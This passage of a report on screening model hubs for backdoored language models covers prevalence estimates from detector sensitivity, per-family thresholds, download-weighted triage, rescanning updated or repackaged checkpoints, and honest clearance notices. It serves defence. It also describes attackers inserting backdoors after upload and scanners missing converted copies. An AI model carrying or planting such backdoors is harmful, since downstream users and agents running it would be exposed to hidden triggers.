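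Edwards and colleagues also give a formula for the standard error, which shows that the problem is worse when backdoors are rare. To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% from the first tier with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, the screener would have to measure the false positive rate on about 560,000 known clean models, but the hub in the example has only 100,000 models in total.

Using only confirmed backdoors avoids most of this problem. If investigation removes every false alarm, the false positive rate is zero and the formula becomes the number confirmed divided by the sensitivity, which gives 79 ÷ 0.79 = 100. The sensitivity still has to be right. If the pipeline catches only 40% of the backdoors that real attackers make, 79 confirmed cases would mean about 200 in total.

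### Separate thresholds for each model family

When a test's accuracy differs between groups, Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to each group separately. Thresholds also need to be set separately for each group. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, used 0.417 for Qwen, 0.389 for Llama and 0.377 for Gemma.

A threshold shared across model families can miss more backdoors even when the total number of alarms is as expected. Suppose the checkpoints are split evenly between two families, and one family's scores are one standard deviation higher for both clean and backdoored models. A shared threshold that flags 10% of all clean models would flag 17% of the clean models in the higher-scoring family and 3% in the lower-scoring one. It would miss 5% of the backdoors in the higher-scoring family and 27% in the lower-scoring one. Overall, it would miss 16 of the 100 backdoors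 at the first tier, compared with 10 if each family had its own threshold.

### Which models to investigate first

Ordering the queue only by score leaves out how many people use each model. In the example, a model that both tiers flag has a 44% chance of being bad, so 50 downloads of it give an expected 22 downloads of a bad model. A model that passes every test has a 1 in 4,800 chance of being bad, but with two million downloads, the expected number is 417. The popular model should therefore come first, unless the screener has other reasons to trust it.

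Thresholds should also depend on how people use a model. Tanveer points out that a model's request to run a program does harm only if the surrounding software carries it out. Models connected to agents with access to files or email should therefore have lower thresholds than models that only produce text for a person to read.

The screener should keep these priority cases separate from the random sample. Popular models are not typical of the hub, so the screener can't use the share of backdoors among them to estimate the number of misses elsewhere.

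### Rescanning after updates

A hub has to retest changed files, because a publisher can add an attack after the first upload, as Mir2k did. A new template needs only the file checks, but new weights must go through the whole pipeline. If 5,000 clean checkpoints received new weights each month, rescanning them would cost about $2,800 and raise about five false alarms a month.

Converted copies also need their own scan. The one backdoored model that Neural Sentinel labelled only "suspicious" was a version packaged for Ollama, while the scanner caught related versions of the same model. Tanveer has not established whether the packaging caused the difference. When a detector improves, models should go through the pipeline again, starting with the most widely used models.

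### What to tell users when nothing turns up

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns against concluding that a drug is harmless because a study detected no harm. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how many patients they studied. A hub that labels a cleared model "safe" gives users no comparable information about how the model was screened.

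A more accurate notice for the example would be: "We found no backdoor in this version of the model. We examined its weights and searched for triggers that produce a fixed response. We expect these tests to miss about one in five backdoors of that kind, and we don't know how many backdoors of other kinds they miss." The notice should also give the date, the test versions and the file hashes, so users can check whether it applies to their copy.

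Models with unresolved alarms need a different notice that describes the evidence, including any suspected trigger, so that others can test it.
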